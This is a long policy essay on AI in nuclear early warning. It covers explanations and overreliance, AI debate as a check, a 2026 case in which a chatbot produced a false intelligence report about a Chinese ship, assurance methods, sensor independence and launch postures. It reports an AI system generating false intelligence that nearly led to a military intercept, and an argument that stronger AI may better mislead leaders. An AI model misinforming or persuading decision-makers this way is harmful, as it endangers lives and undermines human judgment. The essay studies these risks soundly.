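> Satellites detected 40 launches from two missile fields at 2:14. Radars are tracking 36 of the missiles toward bases in Montana and North Dakota. The country gave no notice of a test. Its leaders moved to shelters yesterday. The pattern matches a first strike, not an exercise.

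Most people would find a fluent explanation easier to act on than a number, but it is less clear whether it would help them judge the alarm. In most experiments, explanations have made people believe a machine more without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. The main exceptions are tasks in which people could use the explanation to check the answer.

### What an explanation could give a president

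An experienced officer notices things about an alarm that a newcomer would miss, such as an attack report with no impact points or a missile count that changes at random. Officers get little chance to develop this skill for real attacks because the conditions for intuitive expertise are missing, and a president gets even less. An explanation could point out the cues an expert would look for and the harmless causes they would consider, and give the source of each claim. The president could then understand what was found without having to know where to look.

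The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 shows how useful an explanation could be. Norway had told Russia about the research launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew, and the radar screen could not have shown it. Software that searched incoming notices and added a sentence about the planned launch might have settled the matter at once. A current language model can also draw on accounts of far more false alarms than any officer is likely to remember, so it could suggest moonrise, a falling rocket body or stray exercise data as possible causes.

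Explanations may matter more in attack warning than in most other fields. In Lee and See's account of trust, a person who understands how a machine works can estimate how well it will perform. When nobody has seen the machine face an attack, that understanding is one of the few things people can judge it by.

None of this requires the explanation to be right every time. If it offers a harmless cause that an officer then rules out, the officer loses about a minute.

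### Why the understanding may be an illusion

The people who most need an explanation are the least able to tell when it is wrong. A president who doesn't know what a first strike looks like can't judge whether the detected pattern matches one. Reading that it does may make the president more confident, but it gives them no way to check.

People also overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices worked. A president reading a clear paragraph about an attack would not have to try explaining it that way.

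The explanation may not describe how the machine reached its answer. If a classifier produces a score of 97 percent and a separate language model writes the explanation, the language model may give sensible reasons that played no part in the calculation. The reader would then see a good argument that an attack is under way but learn nothing about how the classifier works.

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) applies a similar worry to nuclear crises, arguing that AI will threaten deterrence by making leaders overconfident. They might, for instance, overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike, and so become more willing to attempt one. Calabria expects that a more powerful AI may make fewer errors but also be better at misleading people.

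This is an argument about the future rather than a measurement, and more convincing errors don't necessarily make a system worse overall. Suppose an older machine is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 80 percent of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 2 percent of cases. If a newer machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases and its users catch only 10 percent of the errors, uncaught errors remain in 0.9 percent of cases, so the newer machine is safer. But if users had caught 95 percent of the older machine's errors, it would have left uncaught errors in only 0.5 percent of cases, and the newer machine would be more dangerous.

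For attack warning, nobody knows either machine's error rate in a real crisis. Calabria's concern seems most serious where a rare error could be catastrophic and users have stopped checking for errors.

### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge a language model's answers. Participants saw multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate it, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did.

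The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the answers were no more accurate. The models in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are much less capable than current ones. But the effect of length comes from how readers respond, and there is no obvious reason why better models would remove it.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people use an AI's advice. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as they were gave recommendations, with or without an explanation. People with AI advice could do better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that benefit. The explanations made people more likely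 to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

When explanations persuade people to accept advice whether or not it is correct, the harm depends on how often the advice is right. The AI in Bansal and colleagues' study was right about 84 percent of the time on reviews, so if explanations persuaded people to accept ten more of its recommendations, about eight would be right. In the crisis example with one false alarm a year, an alarm has a 34 percent chance of being real. If explanations persuaded leaders to believe ten more such alarms, six or seven would be false, and on an ordinary night nearly all would be.

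An explanation that persuades people to accept a machine's answer slightly improves their decisions when the machine is usually right, but makes them worse when its alarms are usually false. A result that looks harmless in a review-reading task can therefore be a bad sign for attack warning.

Defense One (2026) describes two more recent studies with similar implications. Researchers at Wharton reported in January 2026 that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a February paper, Princeton researchers found that a popular chatbot's default conversational style gave users false confidence and reinforced views they already held. An officer who already suspects an attack and asks a chatbot whether the data support that suspicion could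 run into both problems.

### Ease of reading

Even the appearance of a sentence can slightly affect whether people believe it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. They judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often.

Wording can also make a claim seem more accurate. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, found that people rated unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions that did not rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". The difference disappeared when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how poetic it was, which suggests that a simple instruction can remove at least some of the effect.

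These were small effects on statements that people had little reason to care about, and a typeface alone is unlikely to start a war. The larger problem may be that clear writing is no longer a reasonable sign of careful work. An analyst who had not understood the evidence would often write a muddled report, which a supervisor could notice. A language model writes just as smoothly about evidence it has misread, so a supervisor who still relies on clarity will miss those errors.

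### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer, which would explain why explanations so often fail. Spelling out the machine's reasoning is not enough. They also think that most tasks researchers have studied don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the machine gives.

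An explanation can make a machine's answer to a maze easy to check. Finding the way out can take a long time, but if the machine draws its route on the maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. When explanations made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided, they could reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers. People also checked more when they had more to gain from being right.

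By contrast, when an AI labels a beer review positive and highlights the word "crisp" as the reason, the reader still has to judge the whole review, because the highlighted word does not show whether the AI overlooked a complaint further down.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar difference for written answers in an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' study. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

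A contradiction in an explanation is one of the few errors that a reader with no expertise can spot. Software that polishes the text before it reaches a president might remove the contradiction but leave the mistake that caused it. In June 1980, officers recognized the false alarm partly because the numbers on their screens made no sense. A language model summarizing those numbers might have replaced them with a plausible estimate.

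### Admitting doubt and arguing the other side

Designers could also ask the model to express uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues tried this by rewriting explanations to sound more doubtful when the model's internal confidence was lower. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested how 404 people answering medical questions responded when an AI expressed doubt. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

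Both studies support having the machine express doubt when there are good grounds for deciding how much doubt to express. Steyvers and colleagues could match the wording to internal probabilities that helped predict which answers were right. Nobody can check such probabilities against outcomes for a nuclear attack. A warning that opens with "I'm not sure, but" could be just as misleading as one that doesn't, particularly if the attack is real. Using the phrase for every alarm would be accurate, but it would not help an officer tell one alarm from another.

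Another approach is to have the machine argue both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models defend different answers to questions about a story. The models had read the story and could quote from it, but the human judges had not read it. A tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

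Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people already had strong opinions about. Judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after reading either two AI systems arguing opposite sides or a single AI arguing for one side. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about ten percentage points. Judges who began as skeptics of mainstream views also improved, but by less.

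Opposing arguments are worth having in a warning center, where a second model could be told to make the best case that an alarm is false. But a model can write such a case for any alarm, so having one isn't evidence that the alarm is false. The case becomes useful when it cites something an officer can check, as the debaters did when they quoted the story in Khan and colleagues' experiment. That story contained the answer, but no document available to a warning officer reliably contains the enemy's intention, and the enemy may have planted documents to hide it.

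Time is the other difficulty. At around 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, reading two 200-word arguments would take about 100 seconds. Someone with two minutes would have about 20 seconds left to check either of them.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered the report was wrong. CNN revealed this on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

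An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to CNN, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence and generated the conclusion that the ship was carrying the components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) adds that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

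The analyst believed the AI's output, or at least did not detect the mistake in it. The commanders also treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship.

What exposed the error was a closer look at the intelligence behind the report. The passage of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) states that officials "dug deeper" only just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had produced the report with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with the discovery, but CNN's own wording credits officials.)

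These accounts don't give the time between the report and the discovery, but it was long enough for the report to circulate, commanders to plan an interception, and aircraft to take off. That suggests at least hours, and perhaps days, although checking the underlying intelligence may have taken much less time once somebody decided to do it.

The story calls for some caution because the military did not publicly confirm it and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but boarding a ship would not have made war certain. There is no count of how many AI-assisted reports were correct that spring, so the case can't show how often such errors happen. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

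The ship report was an intelligence product, and a missile warning would leave officials far less time. They could stop an interception after the planes had taken off, but a president who fired land-based missiles could not call them back. A ship also has a manifest, an owner, a port of departure and a hold that someone can open, while nobody can open a warhead before it lands.

But reports like this one can enter an attack assessment. If something like the Cold War rule that Blair described still applies, a false report that an enemy was preparing to strike and one false sensor signal would together be enough to produce a high-confidence assessment. Officers might check the sensor signal within minutes but never think to ask whether a chatbot had written the report.

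The chatbot's first answer may have contained signs of where it came from, such as the question, the sources and perhaps some doubtful wording. The second use of AI, to rewrite that answer as a standard report, apparently removed at least the clearest sign, since officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated. The format gave the commanders reason to think that an analyst had done the usual work.

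The false report also shows the limits of making an explanation checkable. Someone could have compared the claim about the cargo with the original intelligence from the start, but nobody did so successfully until aircraft were in the air.

### When every statement is accurate

A leader who checked every fact in an explanation could still use it badly. In their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary weaknesses in human judgment. They say it could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation, even with people still in charge.

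One of those weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin illustrate it with a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill 2 million.

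| What participants saw | Supported the 100,000-death strike | Supported the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear option | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Both nuclear options | About 35% | 5.1% |

When people saw only one option, support was just four percentage points lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people. When the survey later showed them both strikes, support for the larger one fell sharply, but support for using one of the two rose to 40 percent. The smaller strike seemed more acceptable next to the larger one.

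Numbing may not explain the whole result. Some participants may oppose all nuclear strikes on cities, and others may support whatever protects American troops, so neither group would respond much to the number. The side-by-side comparison shows that many participants did care about the number once they had something to compare it with. The participants were also members of the public, who have none of a president's responsibilities.

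Still, every participant had an explicit casualty estimate, and the options they were given changed their choices. An AI that explains a warning also chooses which possibilities to list. A president who reads "full attack, limited attack or test launch" may reason differently from one whose list also includes "computer fault" and "unknown", even though both lists could be accurate as far as they go.

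Slovic and Lin describe an imaginary military exercise that begins when an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving. A worried official thinks the other country may be preparing for an attack. The official might be right, but countries also move launchers to protect them when they fear being attacked. Checking the satellite images again would confirm the movement but wouldn't show which explanation was correct.

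### Testing an explanation

An explanation is evidence of an attack only if the model is less likely to write it during a false alarm than during a real attack. Suppose the alarm has a 34 percent chance of being real, as in the crisis example, and the model would write an equally convincing paragraph in 99 percent of real attacks and 95 percent of false alarms. Reading the paragraph should then raise the reader's estimate from 34 to 35 percent. A reader who becomes 80 percent confident is responding to how convincing the paragraph sounds rather than to the evidence it provides.

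Now suppose an officer telephones a radar site to check one statement in the paragraph. In 95 percent of real attacks the site would confirm it, but in only 5 percent of false alarms. Confirmation would raise the chance of an attack to 91 percent, and a failure to confirm would lower it to about 3 percent. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the missiles, if they exist, have already come within the radar's view.)

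The source of the confirmation matters as much as the answer. If the radar site's screen takes its data from the same faulty computer as the original alarm, it might confirm half of all false alarms instead of 5 percent. The chance of an attack after confirmation would then be 49 percent. Asking the model whether it is sure would be an even weaker check, since it would probably repeat the mistake. A second model could catch the first one's errors in reading the data, but not errors in the data they share.

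This gives a practical test. An explanation makes up for a missing record only as far as someone can check its steps, in the time available, against evidence that the machine did not produce. Applied to the invented paragraph at the start, it might work out like this:

| Statement | Evidence that could check it | Is there time? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detected 40 launches | Raw detections at the ground station | Probably |
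| Radars are tracking 36 missiles toward two states | The radar sites' own data | Probably, once the missiles are in view |
| The country gave no notice of a test | The office that receives such notices | Perhaps |
| Its leaders moved to shelters yesterday | The original intelligence and whoever collected it | Only if someone checked before the alarm |
| The pattern matches a first strike and not an exercise | Nothing except simulated attacks and expectations about the enemy | No |

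The first two statements can justify a good deal of confidence that missiles are in the air. The last one sounds like the conclusion of the paragraph, but it rests mostly on somebody's model of an enemy, and describing that model clearly doesn't make it more reliable.

"Time available" can include more than the president's two or three minutes. Officers have longer than that between the first detection and the briefing, and analysts can check slower intelligence the day before. The statement about leaders moving to shelters might therefore be well supported or almost worthless, depending on how well someone checked it beforehand. A president couldn't do the checking, but could ask which statements someone had checked and against what. A short explanation that included this information would be more useful than a longer one that sounded more complete.

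Past cases fit the test fairly well. In November 1979, it helped to ask whether the sensors had detected any missiles, whereas a fuller description of the simulated attack would not have helped. With the Chinese ship, the check came from the original intelligence, but only after people had acted on the rewritten version for some time.

People often rely on doctors and engineers without checking their reasoning, which could suggest that this standard is too strict. But that reliance is reasonable because they have a record of treating other patients and building other bridges. A machine's record of detecting launches can likewise support its statements about launches, but not its statements about the intentions behind them.

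An explanation that fails the test can still suggest possibilities for officers to check. If a language model suggests that a radar echo might be the moon, an officer can look up where the moon is, and the suggestion is useful whether or not it is right. The model doesn't need a track record for this, because the officer relies on the moon's position and not on the model.

The same standard should apply to reassuring explanations. At Pearl Harbor, a machine could have fluently attributed the radar contact to the friendly bombers that were due, and an officer would still have needed to check that explanation against the number of aircraft on the radar.

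## What can justify reliance when there is no full record?

A leader who cannot look back on past attacks may have other grounds for relying on a warning. Engineers can test the system piece by piece, officers can check one kind of sensor against another, and outside reviewers can look for weaknesses. A government can also arrange its forces so that its leader doesn't have to depend entirely on a warning.

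### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The United States already relies on nuclear weapons that it no longer tests. Before it stopped explosive testing in 1992, confidence in the stockpile depended heavily on the judgment of designers with experience of successful tests, according to the GAO report *Nuclear Weapons*. The directors of three national laboratories now tell the Secretary of Energy in writing each year whether the warheads are safe, reliable and effective, and whether testing needs to resume. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, report that in 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to help with this assessment.

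The method treats a warhead as a series of stages, each of which must perform well enough for the next to work. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed it in 2004 and called these requirements performance "gates". Suppose a stage has to deliver at least 100 units of energy and calculations predict 130. The margin is 30. If the calculations could be off by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty and the stage should work. If they could be off by 40, it might fail. (These numbers are invented.)

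The National Academies judged the method "sound and valuable". They also saw evidence that laboratories could certify some new warhead designs without a nuclear test, and noted that the military used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. A system can therefore deserve considerable confidence before it has ever been used for its intended purpose.

The same method suits parts of a warning system. Engineers know how bright a rocket plume is and how faint a signal a satellite can detect, so they can calculate a margin for detection and check it against daily launches. But the laboratories could compare their calculations with the results of more than a thousand past American tests, while engineers have no past nuclear attack for comparison. Unlike a warhead's physics, judging whether a launch is a deliberate attack also depends on what an enemy wants, and nobody could say what the minimum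 or the margin would be for that.

Suppose tests show that detection, identification, tracking and communication each work in 99 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, all four work in about 96 percent. If nobody knows how often the system would then judge the attack correctly, the tests show only that its overall hit rate is somewhere between zero and 96 percent.

Faults can also lie in the connections between parts. In November 1979, simulated data reached the live system, and separate tests of the sensors and computers beforehand might have found nothing wrong. American nuclear command, control and communications has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, which makes more than 19,900 possible pairs. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who headed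 the Pentagon's AI center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a small error in one AI model could spread through connected systems. He thinks no current simulation can capture the whole system in a real crisis.

### When two kinds of sensor agree

American officers look for confirmation from both satellites and radars, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, explains that the two track a missile independently, so a false signal in one may not appear in the other. For example, clouds that reflect sunlight into a satellite's sensors will not produce a radar track.

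Independent errors very rarely coincide. Suppose satellites and radars each produce ten false signs of attack a year, and officers treat a radar sign as confirmation if it comes within 30 minutes after a satellite sign. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance that a radar error falls within any particular half hour is about

10 × 30 / 525,600 = 0.06%

With ten satellite errors a year, a false confirmation would occur about once in 175 years. That is rarer than once a century, the false alarm rate at which an alarm on an ordinary night is as likely to be real as false. Two mediocre sensors can together achieve a false alarm rate that would take centuries to demonstrate with either sensor alone.

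The benefit largely disappears if even a few errors have a shared cause:

| Cause of errors | How often both sensors falsely agree |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | Once in 175 years |
| 1% of satellite errors also affect the radar report | Once in 9 or 10 years |
| 10% of satellite errors also affect the radar report | Once a year |
| One AI combines both feeds and wrongly reports a confirmed attack once a year | At least once a year |

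If only one error in a hundred is shared, the shared cause produces nearly all false confirmations. Even after ten years without a false confirmation, engineers could not reliably tell which of the first two rows described their system.

In the last row, one program fuses the feeds, so officers see a single assessment based on two sensors. Any mistake the program makes in combining the data affects the whole assessment, and better satellites and radars won't reduce those mistakes. The engine DIU has requested would fuse data this way, so the design is a realistic prospect, at least for missile defense.

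*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so someone has to look outside the data to tell that the attack isn't real. But the outcome would depend as much on how the AI was connected to the warning system as on the AI itself.

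Because the sensors had detected no missiles, a program connected directly to the sensor sites could have exposed the error within seconds, but one that took its data from the affected computers would have missed it.

Officers can keep much of the benefit if each sensor's data reaches them by a separate route, with separate software, and the fused picture supplements those data rather than replacing them. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who has always checked warnings against the raw sensor data. A new machine-learning system makes those data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report a warning that nobody on the crew can check. A designer could easily create the same problem by removing the raw data to simplify the screen.

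Separate routes protect less well against an enemy than against accidental errors. Accidental errors in both systems would coincide only by chance, but someone who broke into both could cause errors at the same time. The calculation of once in 175 years does not estimate how often that would happen.

### Putting the argument in writing

Engineers who cannot prove a system safe by testing often write an assurance argument, in which they state a claim, such as "this system will report at least 95 percent of attacks", and set out the evidence and assumptions behind it. A reader can then see that the claim about detection is based on thousands of real launches, while the claim about recognizing an attack is based on 60 exercises that the designers wrote. Writing the argument down makes a weak step harder to overlook, though it adds no evidence.

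In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) call for nuclear states to quantify such arguments, as regulators of nuclear power plants do. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year. To check a design against that limit, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with an error and branches at each safeguard that might stop it.

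Suppose an AI invents threat data once in ten years. An automatic check misses one such error in 100, human operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the warnings that reach them. The risk is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in ten million a year

This just reaches the limit. But if the operators rely on the same AI to check the data and so miss half the errors, the risk rises to one in 200,000 a year, 50 times the limit. The chance that leaders act is also a guess, as it was for Barrett and colleagues.

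Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organizational failures poorly, and that countries may find they cannot calculate the risk with confidence. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, provided nobody mistakes the final number for a measurement. The tree is mainly useful for showing which safeguards depend on one another.

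Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI*, give developers a standard way to tell users how much is known about an AI system. Most of the team works at Sandia and Los Alamos, two of the laboratories that certify warheads. They rate a system for one particular task on five dimensions, from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). To reach a level, a system must meet every requirement for it. They give two examples, ChatGPT with the now outdated GPT-4 model, and PhaseNet, a program that picks out earthquake waves in sensor data:

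| Dimension | ChatGPT answering nuclear science questions | PhaseNet finding earthquake waves in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| How well its performance is known | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

The performance rating measures how much people know about a system's performance, not how well the system performs. PhaseNet reaches level 3 even though it finds only about 80 percent of the waves, because its developers measured that figure on the right task and estimated its uncertainty at 5 points either way. ChatGPT gets level 2 because its scores came from general science tests, not nuclear questions.

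On this scale, a system that detects rocket launches could earn level 3 for performance. The same system could earn level 2 at most for recognizing a nuclear attack, because level 3 requires a systematic evaluation on that task. Level 1, for performance that is "unknown or unknowable", might be fairer. A president who saw both ratings would know that the system had been systematically evaluated on detecting launches but not on recognizing an attack. The scale's weakness is that the rating depends on the choice of task. A developer could rate the system only for "missile warning" and report just the launch-detection result.

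The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes testing operators along with the system. Strategic Command and four other defense and nuclear bodies would write a standard risk assessment, and the Pentagon's AI office would carry it out with Strategic Command. Testers would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, attack the system to see how it and its operators respond, and check whether operators rely on it too much when tired, distracted or under pressure. The overreliance test could finally include serving warning crews, though only with simulated attacks.

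A single assessment also goes out of date when developers retrain the model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews that cover AI, which are periodic, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The organization doubts that AI systems mostly behave as designed or that engineers can test them adequately, both of which earlier reviews could assume about the systems they covered. It also points out that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the technology.

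The second problem arose in an exercise for the US State Department. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it. Players trusted human sources more than machines, but people who can't evaluate a machine can't tell whether their distrust is justified. A review team would need experts from both fields, and could still overlook a cause of false alarms, as the designers at Thule overlooked the moon.

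### How sure would a leader have to be?

All these methods try to justify more trust in a warning. How much trust a leader needs depends on the consequences of being wrong.

Let p be the chance that an attack is under way. Count the harm of failing to launch before a real attack lands as 1, and the harm of a mistaken launch as 10. A leader who launches risks an average harm of 10 × (1 − p), and one who waits risks an average harm of p. Launching is the better choice only if

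p > 10 × (1 − p), which means p > 10/11, or about 91%

The same calculation works for other ratios. The right-hand columns use the earlier rates of attacks and false alarms, and show how many times likelier the pattern on the screens must be in an attack than in a false alarm:

| A mistaken launch is worse by a factor of | Chance of attack must exceed | Strength of evidence needed, ordinary night | Strength of evidence needed, crisis |
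|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 91% | 1,000 | 19 |
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 100,000 | 1,900 |

In the crisis example, an independent radar check raised the chance of an attack from 34 to 91 percent. That would bring a leader roughly to the threshold if the ratio is 10, but leave them far below it if the ratio is 100.

The ratio is a value judgment, but people can easily set it too low by counting deaths from the incoming warheads as a harm of waiting. Launching American missiles would not stop those warheads, so the people in their path would die either way. The harm of waiting includes only what a prompt launch would have prevented, chiefly the loss of missiles in their silos and perhaps of the leader's ability to give an order. The harm of a mistaken launch includes the entire nuclear war it would start.

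Forces that can survive a strike further reduce the harm that waiting could do. If most of a country's warheads are on submarines that an enemy can't find, the country can retaliate hours or days later. Suppose this cuts the harm from waiting to a tenth. The ratio rises from 10 to 100, and the threshold from 91 to 99 percent. A leader would hardly ever become 99 percent sure of an attack within minutes and so would nearly always wait, which means the decision would depend very little on how accurate the warning was.

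A country with a few vulnerable missiles is in the opposite position. If waiting could cost it every weapon it has, its leader might put the ratio at 2, and then a 67 percent chance of attack would be enough. The same warning software would be much more dangerous there. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's forces and plans. It notes, for example, that removing silo-based missiles would end the need to launch them on warning, but it takes no position on whether to remove them.

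AI could also undo this protection by helping an enemy find submarines, as both that article and Shanahan's warn. Waiting would then be riskier, and the threshold would fall even if the warning system had not changed.

### Waiting for proof

Falcone and colleagues propose that the United States give up "launch-under-attack", the option to fire before incoming warheads land. The country adopted that posture in 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet strike could destroy its land-based missiles and command posts before it could respond. Falcone and colleagues want to replace it with "decide-under-attack", an idea from Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD.

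Under this posture, a president who received a warning could order a delayed attack by some or all of the nuclear forces. The president might ready the submarines and land-based missiles, for example, but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. Crews would hold their fire while officers looked for better evidence, such as agreement from more sensors or confirmation that warheads had landed. The president would cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false. If the warning was real and the president died or lost contact, the forces could still carry out the order.

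They also argue that the fear behind the 1979 decision is no longer justified. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran simulations in which hundreds of land-based missiles survived a first strike. The United States would also have fewer military targets to hit, because many Russian silos would already be empty.

Defenders of prompt launch reply that an enemy who expects the United States to wait may think a first strike is more likely to succeed, so the option to launch early could help prevent the attack. They add that simulations of how many missiles would survive are also not a record of what happens in a real attack. The number that survived a real strike would depend on the accuracy of the enemy's warheads, and the communications needed to launch the remaining missiles might not survive. They also argue that prompt launch is only an option, which a president can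 already decline.

Falcone and colleagues answer the last of these by arguing that the option creates pressure to hurry, because a president who lets it expire will be blamed if the attack is real. The point about deterrence is harder to settle. Suppose prompt launch would cause one mistaken war in 10,000 years, and that a war is equally bad however it begins. Waiting is then worse if it raises the rate of real attacks from one in 1,000 years to more than one in 909 years. Nobody could measure a difference that small, so the choice depends on judgments about enemies that nobody can check against a record.

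The proposal has its own difficulty when the president can't be reached. If crews fire unless someone cancels, a false alarm followed by a communications failure would start a war. Falcone and colleagues recognize that an enemy or terrorist group might try to cause this, but think the delay and backup communications would make it hard. If crews instead fire only after proof that warheads have landed, that proof would probably have to come from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Those sensors have never faced an attack either, although an explosion on American soil is much easier to confirm than an enemy's intention.

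Even with these problems, waiting for proof changes the machine's task from assessing what a launch means before impact to detecting whether a city or a missile field has been hit.

### The case for AI in warning

AI might make early warning better as well as riskier. Agahi suggests that it could spot unusual patterns in sensor readings and recognize when a fault, not an attack, had caused an alarm. This could be one of its most valuable uses, since faulty equipment has caused several of the known false alarms. Engineers could also test this use against a record of real faults, because sensors break down often enough to provide one.

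Faster processing could also give leaders more time, as the Federation of American Scientists expects. If AI took five minutes off the earlier steps, a president's two or three minutes to decide would roughly triple, and the president could use the extra time to telephone a radar site. But a government might use the time saved differently, for instance by demanding a faster decision. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning but thinks much shorter decision timelines, or less human involvement, would probably do more harm than good.

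Sankaran expects only small gains in speed, because the existing system is already fast. He would rather have an algorithm that supports restraint by looking for evidence that an alert is false. He suggests training it on past false alerts, but few serious ones are well documented, and their causes mostly differed. They might work better as a list of possible causes to check than as training data.

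An AI program that can only recommend waiting is more attractive to a country whose forces can survive an attack. The country could still retaliate if the program wrongly dismissed a real attack, and correctly dismissing a false alarm might prevent a war. Such a program therefore needs less of a track record than one that can recommend launching, as long as waiting would not stop the country from retaliating.

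### What governments have promised

By December 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent or main statement | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|
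| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Arguably, through "informing" |
| Britain and France | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022, with the United States) | Arguably, through "informing" |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | Not explicitly |
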